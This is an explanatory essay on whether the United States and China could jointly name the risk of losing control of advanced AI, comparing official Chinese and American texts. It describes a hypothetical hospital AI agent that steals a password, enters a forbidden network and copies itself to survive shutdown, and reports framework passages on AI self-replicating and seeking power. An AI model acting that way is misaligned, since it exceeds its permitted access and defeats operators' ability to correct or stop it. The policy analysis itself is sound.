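# Whether the United States and China could jointly acknowledge the risk of losing control of advanced AI

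## What it would mean for two governments to name loss of control together

Many researchers and some officials fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results. As of December 2026, the governments of the United States and China are discussing AI risks. They held a first dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). They have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the US side reports an understanding that humans will take part in military decisions. The question is whether any text that both governments accept names the danger of losing control. Answering it takes close reading, because the two governments often describe the same conversation in different words.

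### Loss of control, misalignment and misuse

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Misalignment, which can lead to loss of control, means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Misuse is harm that people do with AI as a tool, rather than harm that comes from the system's own behaviour. All three terms come up most often in discussions of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

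A hypothetical case shows the difference between misalignment and loss of control. A hospital gives an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software, the job of speeding up its billing computers, and forbids it to touch the network that holds patient records. The agent finds that the records network has spare capacity, takes an administrator's password from an old file and uses it to move its work there. Nobody asked for this and the instructions forbade it, so this is misalignment. If technicians notice within the hour and shut the agent down, the hospital has had little more than a scare. If the agent has already copied itself onto machines unknown to the technicians, and restarts each time they shut it down, the hospital has lost control of it.

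Suppose a blackmailer points the same agent at the same network and tells it to lock the records until the hospital pays. The patients may suffer just as much, but this is misuse, because the agent is doing what its user wants. The categories can overlap, since the agent might keep spreading after the ransom arrives, when even the blackmailer would want it to stop.

In diplomacy, it is easier for a government to warn of misuse than of loss of control. Warnings about misuse are usually about someone else, such as criminals, terrorists or the other side's hackers. To warn of loss of control, a government has to admit that its own companies might build something they cannot stop.

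Specialists sometimes differ on which AI dangers they expect the two governments to discuss. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collected several specialists' views. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had sharpened concern in both capitals about cyber, biosecurity and loss-of-control risks. His colleague Lizzi Lee saw a reason for Beijing to support a protocol on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and crisis communication. Such a protocol could be useful without covering loss of control.

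### From a remark to a treaty

The lightest form of official statement is a single official's remark, which binds no one but can embarrass the speaker's own government if its policy later contradicts it. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His wording shifted from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and later to the launch of a "major military operation", according to the quotations in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An undertaking about any military decision is much broader than one about major operations, and it is unclear from the interview which Xi accepted. A week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed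 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

A readout, which is one government's published account of a meeting, carries more authority. It commits that government politically but not legally, and it does not commit the other government, which need not endorse it. China's account of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military understanding. In it, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, wrote that "the two sides agreed" to map out an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it attributed the sentence on AI to Xi alone, so even China did not claim that Trump had agreed to it.

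Governments can also publish separate lists of what they have agreed, as the United States and China did after the September summit in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The items on AI, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted together, are nearly identical. Both provide for a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The American version, however, uses "SI", short for super intelligence, which since September 2026 has been the Trump administration's official name for all artificial intelligence, not only AI that surpasses humans. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use that name, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"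 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's list has no such item and uses "AI" throughout.

The similarity of the two sentences suggests that negotiators agreed on the wording. Each government is still responsible only for its own list and can drop or rename items in it, as the "SI" case shows. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

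States often accept a multilateral declaration by consensus, which means without a vote and without each state having to sign it or endorse every line. A government that dislikes a paragraph can let it pass and explain its reservations afterwards. The declaration carries some political weight for everyone who accepted it, but it is weaker evidence of what two particular governments would be willing to tell each other, since either may have gone along simply to avoid objecting alone.

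In a joint statement, both governments issue one text, so neither can later treat the words as the other's opinion. The commitment is normally political, and no court will enforce it. But a joint statement can also contain separate positions. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, which opened the way to relations between Washington and Beijing, each side stated its own position on disputed matters in its own paragraphs. A joint statement on AI could do the same, with a Chinese paragraph on human control beside an American one on military decisions, and the two governments would then have agreed on little.

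A memorandum of understanding falls between a joint statement and a treaty. It sets out working arrangements, and governments usually draft it to avoid creating legal duties. The American and Chinese militaries have agreed to conclude one on crisis communication and prevention, according to Xinhua. A treaty binds states under international law and outlasts the leaders who sign it. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify a treaty.

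Legal force matters less for an acknowledgment of risk, though, because a sentence that describes a danger doesn't require anyone to do anything. In a treaty, it would probably appear in the preamble, where it would help lawyers interpret the duties that follow. Its value comes from both governments accepting the same words, which they can do in a joint statement without Senate approval.

### Four questions for any text

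A joint acknowledgment, then, is a statement in words both governments accept that loss of control is a risk they share. Four questions show how near a given text comes to that:

1. Is it one text or two?
2. Does it name the AI system's own behaviour as the cause?
3. Does it reach beyond weapons?
4. Does it call the harm catastrophic?

A single joint text leaves each government less room to tell its own public something different. Two separate texts could still amount to a joint acknowledgment if the sentence about losing control were the same in both. But someone would have to check that the English and Chinese versions match, and a phrase such as "human control" has several meanings.

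Most official language on AI falls short of naming the AI itself as a possible cause of harm. In China's readout of the September talks, as Stan reported in *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that the two sides jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which refers to what users do. Bessent came somewhat closer in a speech on 10 November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He expected a direct channel through which either nation could alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. Such an incident might be a model acting against instructions, but it might equally be the theft of a model or an attack in which somebody used it.

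Calls for human control are harder to classify. At the September summit, Xi spoke of ensuring that AI development "is always under human control", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That states a goal without naming the threat to it. A listener may reasonably infer that AI could otherwise slip out of control, but a government could truthfully deny having said so.

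The question about weapons exists because a military promise can be sincere and complete without covering the wider problem. A government can promise that no machine will launch a missile without a person's approval, and never consider whether a civilian research model could get out of its developer's computers. The September lists do not limit the dialogue to weapons, but they name no particular risk.

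The existing vocabulary sets no lower limit on severity. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the new channel. "Catastrophic" should mean something on the scale of mass death or the collapse of services on which a whole country depends. Some of the people who build these systems consider worse outcomes possible. ABC News reported that a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade at 10%. The analysts ABC consulted disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, but some accepted that out-of-control AI was in theory a threat to both powers. Two governments could likewise agree that a possible harm would be catastrophic while differing widely on its likelihood, because the word describes only the size of the harm.

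However serious its tone, a text is a joint acknowledgment only if it traces the danger to the system's own behaviour and both governments endorse it. If it meets both conditions, the other two answers, on reach and severity, show how much the governments have admitted.

A hypothetical joint statement might read, "The two sides agree that advanced AI systems may act in ways their operators did not intend, with serious consequences, and that a human must approve any use of force."

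The sentence's opening words, "the two sides agree", do not prove that there is a single text, since Xinhua used the same phrase in a list that China published by itself. A reader has to find out whether Washington also issued the sentence, and in what form. If the Chinese version had "may be used" where the English has "may act", it would be a warning about people rather than machines, and the governments would have agreed only on the part about force.

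The English wording does fairly well on cause. It describes systems acting against their operators' intentions, which is misalignment, but it does not describe loss of control, because nothing in it suggests that the operators might be unable to stop the systems. The result on reach is mixed. The sentence describes the danger in general terms, but the only duty it creates concerns force, so an official who later called it a military agreement would be half right. It fails on severity, because "serious consequences" could mean an afternoon's fall in share prices.

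### Why these two governments

The strongest models of late 2026 come from American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their closest competitors are Chinese. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to maintain their technological lead, and he thought China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne. But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, ABC News reported.

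Washington and Beijing therefore have legal authority over most of the places where developers could first lose control of a frontier system. Other governments can publish statements on loss of control, and an escaped system might well cause damage on their territory, but they have few of the relevant laboratories to supervise.

Each government also has reason to doubt a warning from the other alone. Lee writes in DigiChina, for example, that Chinese officials this year at first regarded the reported powers of Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for keeping the model from Chinese users. They later worried that American firms might develop powerful cyber tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed.

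## What Chinese officials and documents say about AI getting out of control

Chinese officials and documents mostly use two terms when discussing control of AI. Officials have long asked for AI that is *kekong* (可控), "controllable", but they also use this term for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. *Shikong* (失控), "out of control", is rarer in leaders' speeches but less ambiguous, because it refers to the loss of control itself.

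The table gives the main texts, starting with the most authoritative issuer. The translations are literal.

| Text | Issuer and date | Force | Key phrase | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision | Communist Party Central Committee, July 2024 | Binds Party bodies and steers the state, but is not a law | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 | "establish a system for supervising AI safety" |
| Study session on AI | Xi Jinping to the Politburo, April 2025 | Political instruction | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable" |
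| World AI Conference speech | Xi Jinping, 17 July 2026 | Political guidance | 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve" |
| Remarks at Davos | Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, 21 January 2025 | None | 灰犀牛 | "grey rhino" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government, October 2023 | Diplomatic proposal | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
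| Global AI Governance Action Plan | Chinese government, July 2025 | Diplomatic proposal | 安全可控 | "safe and controllable" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 and 2.0 | TC260, a national standards committee, September 2024 and September 2025 | Technical guidance | 与人类争夺控制权 | "vying with humans for control" |

The most specific language comes from a lower-level body, a standards committee that describes an AI system competing with people for control. The Party's highest bodies ask more generally for supervision and controllability, with the partial exception of Xi's July 2026 speech.

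### From the Third Plenum to Shanghai

The Central Committee set its reform programme at the Third Plenum in July 2024. The plenum's decision contains one clause on supervising AI, in the part on national security. The clause uses the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security, so it could authorise work on AI systems that escape human control or on defending against hackers.

*AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, reports that China released a new National Emergency Response Plan on 25 February 2025, replacing the 2005 version. The plan lists AI safety among the risks officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. The newsletter also reports that three days later Xi led a Politburo session on public security that grouped AI with food safety and industrial accidents. Neither the plan nor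 the account of the session specifies what an AI system might do. But the emergency plan instructs Chinese officials, and few foreigners will read it, so its mention of AI is hard to explain as diplomacy.

The Politburo held a session on AI in April 2025. In a *Time* essay that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Brian Tse of Concordia AI called the session rare and noted that Xi had warned of "unprecedented" risks. According to the official account, Xi paired those risks with unprecedented opportunities and asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

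Fifteen months later, Xi presented the same list to a foreign audience when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua published the speech in Chinese as 习 (2026), *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*, and in English as Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. In the second of its four points, on risk, Xi called for monitoring, warning and response systems to prevent misuse ("abuses and malicious use") and to keep AI always under human control. Taken alone, the call for human control is a stock phrase. The Chinese wording repeats the 2023 Initiative character for character, and Xi said much the same to Trump in September.

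Xi went further in his closing paragraph, telling the conference that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how to regulate it and the more promptly measures against *shikong* (loss of control) must improve. The text was published, so the head of the Party and the state is on record as saying that loss of control requires countermeasures.

Xi did not say what would cause AI to get out of control, and his use of *shikong* fits either of two senses of the word. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) distinguished these senses after finding no established definition of *shikong* for AI in Chinese writing. In the first, a thing fails to operate by set rules or as people wish, which is close to misalignment. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it, which is close to loss of control.

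Xi did not dwell on the risk of losing control. *习言道｜人工智能向何处去* (袁, 2026), a commentary from the state-run China News Service, sums up the speech in eight characters, 向上向善、造福人类, roughly "upward and good, for the benefit of humanity". The line on *shikong* (loss of control) appears only near the end. Xi's concrete offers were 5,000 training places for developing countries, AI application centres with six regional groupings and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of them concerned keeping advanced systems under control. Immediately after the sentence on human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, analysed the speech as an open AI strategy with consequences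 for competition with the United States.

Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, described unchecked global competition in AI at Davos as a "grey rhino", a highly probable threat that people neglect. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which no driver can accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI considered the term "grey rhino" significant because senior officials rarely apply it to a specific risk, and in finance its use had accompanied government action. However, Ding applied the term to competition between countries. That competition may lead developers to lose control of an AI system, but he did not say so.

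### Proposals to other governments

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, sets out principles that China asks other states to support. One principle, quoted in *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, is to keep raising the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. The Initiative also calls on developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable and to keep them under human control. Unlike Xi's Shanghai speech, it assigns this task to someone, though developers do not have to comply.

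The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has less on the subject. It lists "safe and controllable" as a principle, but its paragraph on safety covers testing, sharing information about threats and preventing misuse, and doesn't mention that a system might resist its operators. Both proposals make control a goal without describing a threat to it, although a Chinese standards committee had already described one by the time Beijing published the second.

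### The second AI Safety Governance Framework

That committee is TC260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet and AI. It released its first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The introduction presents the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reprinted it in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The first version already included, as an extreme case, an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025).

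The second version followed on 15 September 2025. China's computer emergency response centre organised the drafting under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, and the official announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, describes it as a "technical document". It is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found the country's most influential government-linked technical bodies in the acknowledgments, along with Alibaba and Huawei.

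*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run *China Daily*, quoted the framework's central passage. According to the passage, sudden "leaps" in intelligence cannot be ruled out, and an AI might then acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". Official Chinese documents are rarely more direct about the cause of such a risk, because the passage describes an AI that could do this without orders from a criminal or foreign government.

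The passage is a weak explanation, however. It starts from a jump in intelligence that it does not account for, and it treats self-awareness as a step towards a struggle for power. Many researchers who worry about losing control think self-awareness is unnecessary, and that misalignment would be enough if the system could pursue its aim better without interference. The hospital's billing agent, for example, did not have to be conscious to copy itself. The framework's preface says that progress in reasoning models and in small, capable open models had been "beyond expectation". This is a reason to expect more surprises, but it does not explain why a more intelligent system would seek power.

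The second version's countermeasures include a new governance principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application and prevention of loss of control"), and a new appendix on trustworthy AI that puts human control first. Under the appendix, developers should build a control system into the critical stages of an AI system so that people keep the final decision. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations". According to Jiang, the appendix also requires value alignment, which means shaping a system's aims to fit human values. Among the more than thirty measures for the stages of a system's life, Geopolitechs mentions being able to roll a model back to an earlier version during development and logging its activity in operation.

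The drafters also proposed five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on where the system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. Such a scale could eventually help two governments decide what counts as catastrophic.

Circuit breakers are a poor match for the danger the framework describes because they work only on a system that its operators can still reach. An AI that has acquired outside computers and copied itself may keep running after someone switches off the original. Checks before release suit that scenario better, and the framework calls for an AI safety assessment system. Sheehan and Singer thought this recommendation particularly notable but cautioned that the science of measuring AI safety is immature in China and elsewhere.

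### When *shikong* means something else

The framework covers nearly thirty risks, and searching for *shikong* ("loss of control") is an unreliable way to find the ones about an AI system's own behaviour. One entry concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It warns that extremists or terrorists could learn from a model how to make such weapons. This is a risk of misuse, and the proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. The warning that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones is also about misuse.

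Both versions also reflect the Party's interest in what it calls information content risks. The second version adds concerns about falling demand for labour, the electricity and water that data centres consume, and users who become emotionally dependent on humanlike chatbots. It also predicts that AI will upset conventional views on employment, childbirth and education. According to Jiang, the passage about a struggle for control appears among these "derivative" risks, a category that SESEC describes as new in the second version. Because of that placement, an official skimming the list could mistake the end of human control for another social side effect.

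State television uses the word *shikong* ("out of control") more loosely. In October 2026 the broadcaster CCTV aired a programme on AI and relations with Washington, whose text is in 卢 (2026), *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*. In it an American reporter, in Chinese translation, described how an intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified a ship's cargo and nearly prompted the US military to board the vessel. The reporter warned that the situation could have gone *shikong*, in the sense of escalation between armed people. The programme later covered control of AI itself, including whether humans could still ensure that machines with near-human or greater abilities would run as expected. Its examples of AI "crossing the line" all came from the American company OpenAI.

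### Standards and laws since 2025

TC260 began turning its first framework into standards within four months. In January 2025 it circulated a draft plan of 24 current and future standards. The plan included loss of control and alignment among the subjects for new standards. It also proposed a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. On 22 September 2025 the committee released guidelines on emergency response. They set out how to classify and grade AI security incidents but do not explicitly address frontier AI risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted.

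TC260's priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, still included guardrails, along with agent safety and the grading of AI applications, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At a meeting a few days earlier, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results.

A TC260 report on AI agents from the same year deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for people to intervene, which Concordia AI, in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, took as a sign of some concern about human control. The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*,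 TC260 had issued a third version of its framework by 23 September 2026, and China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks earlier that month.

Legislators have done less. In March 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law later that year added a provision on AI, but Concordia AI judged the provision to be a policy signal that created no new obligations for developers.

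### Concern at the top, or diplomatic positioning

Those who think Beijing is sincere can point out that the second framework came out at a domestic event, China's annual Cybersecurity Week. A week later, at the United Nations, China promoted a different initiative, about spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan and Singer concluded from this, and from the first framework's record of producing standards, that the second framework was mainly meant for a domestic audience. They also identified a motive unrelated to diplomacy. An AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control, and the Party usually resists losing control.

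There is also evidence for the sceptical reading. Both frameworks appeared with official English translations, and their drafters tied them to a diplomatic initiative. In late 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that official accounts of the main sessions of the World Internet Conference, a state-backed gathering, barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. Concordia AI inferred that experts rather than top leaders were driving the discussion of frontier risks there. Xi's closing paragraph in Shanghai has since weakened that inference, though it is only one sentence in a speech mostly about development and cooperation. The CCTV programme fits the sceptical reading better, because it raised the danger of runaway AI with Chinese viewers without telling them that a Chinese company might produce it.

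Speeches can be sincere and still change little, so what the state requires of developers is a better test. Tse pointed out that regulators require safety assessments before companies release generative AI, and that by mid-2025 they had removed more than 3,500 non-compliant products. The Cyberspace Administration removed them in a campaign against the abuse of AI, whose targets included apps that undress people in photographs and tools that clone voices without consent. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and employment playing a smaller part. The standards that moved fastest after the first framework were those on labelling AI-generated content, and labelling is now mandatory. None of these rules requires developers to test whether a model copies itself or resists being shut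 down.

This is stronger evidence about priorities than about sincerity. According to Geopolitechs, the Cyberspace Administration has grown cautious about binding law on AI in general and prefers to influence the field through TC260's yearly updates. It has not neglected loss of control in particular. Some security experts also fear falling behind. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security services, rejected the idea of developing first and governing later, but also listed developing AI more slowly than other countries as a national security risk. Concordia AI, which summarised the essay, found no explicit discussion of loss-of-control scenarios in it. A government that fears both ungoverned AI and falling behind has reason to issue guidance and delay binding requirements.

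In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed commitments to fund safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and accept outside oversight. CAICT asked them to report on implementation by March 2025, but nobody can enforce the commitments. Concordia AI noted that the commitments put less emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds than those companies made in Seoul earlier in 2024.

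*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that American leaders would take Beijing's rhetoric seriously while Chinese frontier companies had worse safety and transparency practices than any American rival. The writer had heard an anonymous claim that DeepSeek privately tests its models for dangerous capabilities, but put the chance that it runs state-of-the-art tests below one in five. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a detailed safety framework, but the writer did not count it as a frontier developer. The writer thought a binding Chinese law might change American minds if it were at least as strong as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

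That is fairly demanding, since SB 53 is a state law and Beijing would be legislating for a whole country. A smaller step would also be informative. If Beijing made TC260's planned standard on guardrails mandatory, with a test that a model must pass before release, some Chinese developers would have to delay products because of the risk of *shikong*. So far, Chinese companies have had to give up very little because of the leadership's concern about losing control.

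## What US administrations have said about losing control of AI

For about a year, the United States had a legal duty tied to what an AI system might do by itself, which Chinese rules still lack. President Joe Biden created it through an executive order in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An executive order instructs federal agencies and has legal force, but the next president can cancel it with a signature. Most official American language on losing control of AI has appeared in executive orders, plans or speeches, and very little is in federal law.

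### Biden's definition of a dangerous model

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test their most capable models before release, with outside help, for risks that included weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. Self-replication stood out because a model might attempt it without any criminal asking it to.

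That September, Biden told the UN General Assembly that people should govern AI, "not the other way around". Like Xi's calls for human control, this was a goal, but Biden's version explicitly raised the possibility that AI might end up governing people.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, described the risk more exactly. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

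The first two examples are misuse. The third is usually read as loss of control, and I think rightly, but the drafting is loose.

"Permitting" could mean that the model does the evading or that a person does it with the model's help. The first reading is more likely because a neighbouring clause required developers to report the results of any tests they had run for "self-replication or propagation", which only the software itself can do.

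That reporting duty was the part with legal force. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry. The duty applied to companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The order did not require them to test for self-replication, and it gave officials no power to stop a release. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

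The Biden administration used its gravest language for dangers other than losing control of AI. Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London about "existential" threats from AI, citing cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons. The order called AI evading human control a "serious risk," the same term it used for cyberattacks and bioweapons.

Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, of 24 October 2024, directed the AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers were to examine whether models could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and automate the development of other models that could do the same. The quoted phrase would cover both a model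 that behaves badly on a criminal's instructions and one that does so against everybody's instructions, although only the second is misaligned.

### Repeal, Paris and the Action Plan

The Trump White House argued that Biden's order burdened companies and threatened American technological leadership. It offered no finding that models would stay under control. On 23 January 2025 Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and required officials to review everything done under Biden's order. The review covered the National Security Memorandum because Biden had issued it to carry out a section of his order, but Trump did not revoke the memorandum by name.

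Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, adding that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. His speech was about opportunity, excessive regulation, ideological bias and jobs. The dangers he discussed were authoritarian governments stealing AI or using it for censorship and surveillance.

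In May 2025, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He did not call the scenario absurd. His concern was about the US acting alone, which is different from Trump's later objection. A joint acknowledgment would at least address Vance's concern.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control could count as a demonstrable risk if a test demonstrated it, but all three examples involve someone using a model to do harm.

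The Trump administration's most useful text on control is in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan acknowledges that the "inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Control, as researchers use the term, means methods of keeping a model within limits even if its aims are wrong. Robustness means resistance to attempts to trick the model.

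The plan justified this on practical grounds, since military commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict, particularly where lives are at stake. It did not say that an unpredictable system might also escape its operators' control, though the two concerns are closely related. Its section on national security risks covered cyberattacks and weapons, and its introduction promised only to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". Still, the plan acknowledged that US companies don't fully understand their own AI systems, which is a good part of the argument for worrying about loss of control.

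On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to govern AI centrally. He did not deny the risk of losing control of AI, and his objection did not rule out a joint statement by two governments, which would involve no international body.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

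Trump had said little about AI systems acting on their own until September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The next day, Trump told reporters that "we can put guardrails" but that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he wanted to keep the American lead and thought winning would itself help deal with the risks.

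Trump was blunter in a post on 14 September, quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and described the hoax as the idea "that AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World", with robots marching into cities. American officials have rarely named an AI system as the cause of a catastrophe so plainly, though Trump did so to deny the risk. The image of marching robots made it easier to deny, but a model can escape its developer's computers without any robots. Trump also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with calling the risk a hoax, because it implies there is something to guard against.

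Ten days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi then spoke at the White House about keeping AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) treated the two men's remarks as contrasting, and it is hard to read them otherwise.

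#### The new name and the accord

On 29 September Trump signed the order renaming AI, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" became the preferred federal term in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump objected to the old name because "artificial" suggests something fake. In footage that the Chinese broadcaster CCTV showed with a translation, reproduced by 卢, he compared this complaint to his view of the news media and insisted that the technology was real.

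Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI) changed little in law. SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term (Stanciuc, 2026). The only consultation Trump cited was a Truth Social poll of his followers, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". He gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. The statute, from 2020, describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Lawmakers who wanted to cover misalignment would have reason to revisit that wording, because a misaligned system may pursue other objectives.

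American officials also lose a useful distinction with the renaming. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, the kind they most fear losing control of. The word now also covers software as simple as a spam filter, so a US promise to manage the risks of "SI" could refer to almost any AI system.

On the same day Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and the terms, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set them out, provide for four layers of checks:

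- Companies monitor the capabilities and "alignment" of their models during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

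The first item is remarkable in a document Trump signed fifteen days after the "hoax" post. The accord makes companies responsible for preventing their models from entering another organisation's computers when nobody meant them to, which would be a case of a model acting on its own. Mascellino connected the wording to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had gone beyond their test environments. However, the accord does not suggest that people might be unable to stop such a model, and its terms do not mention catastrophe.

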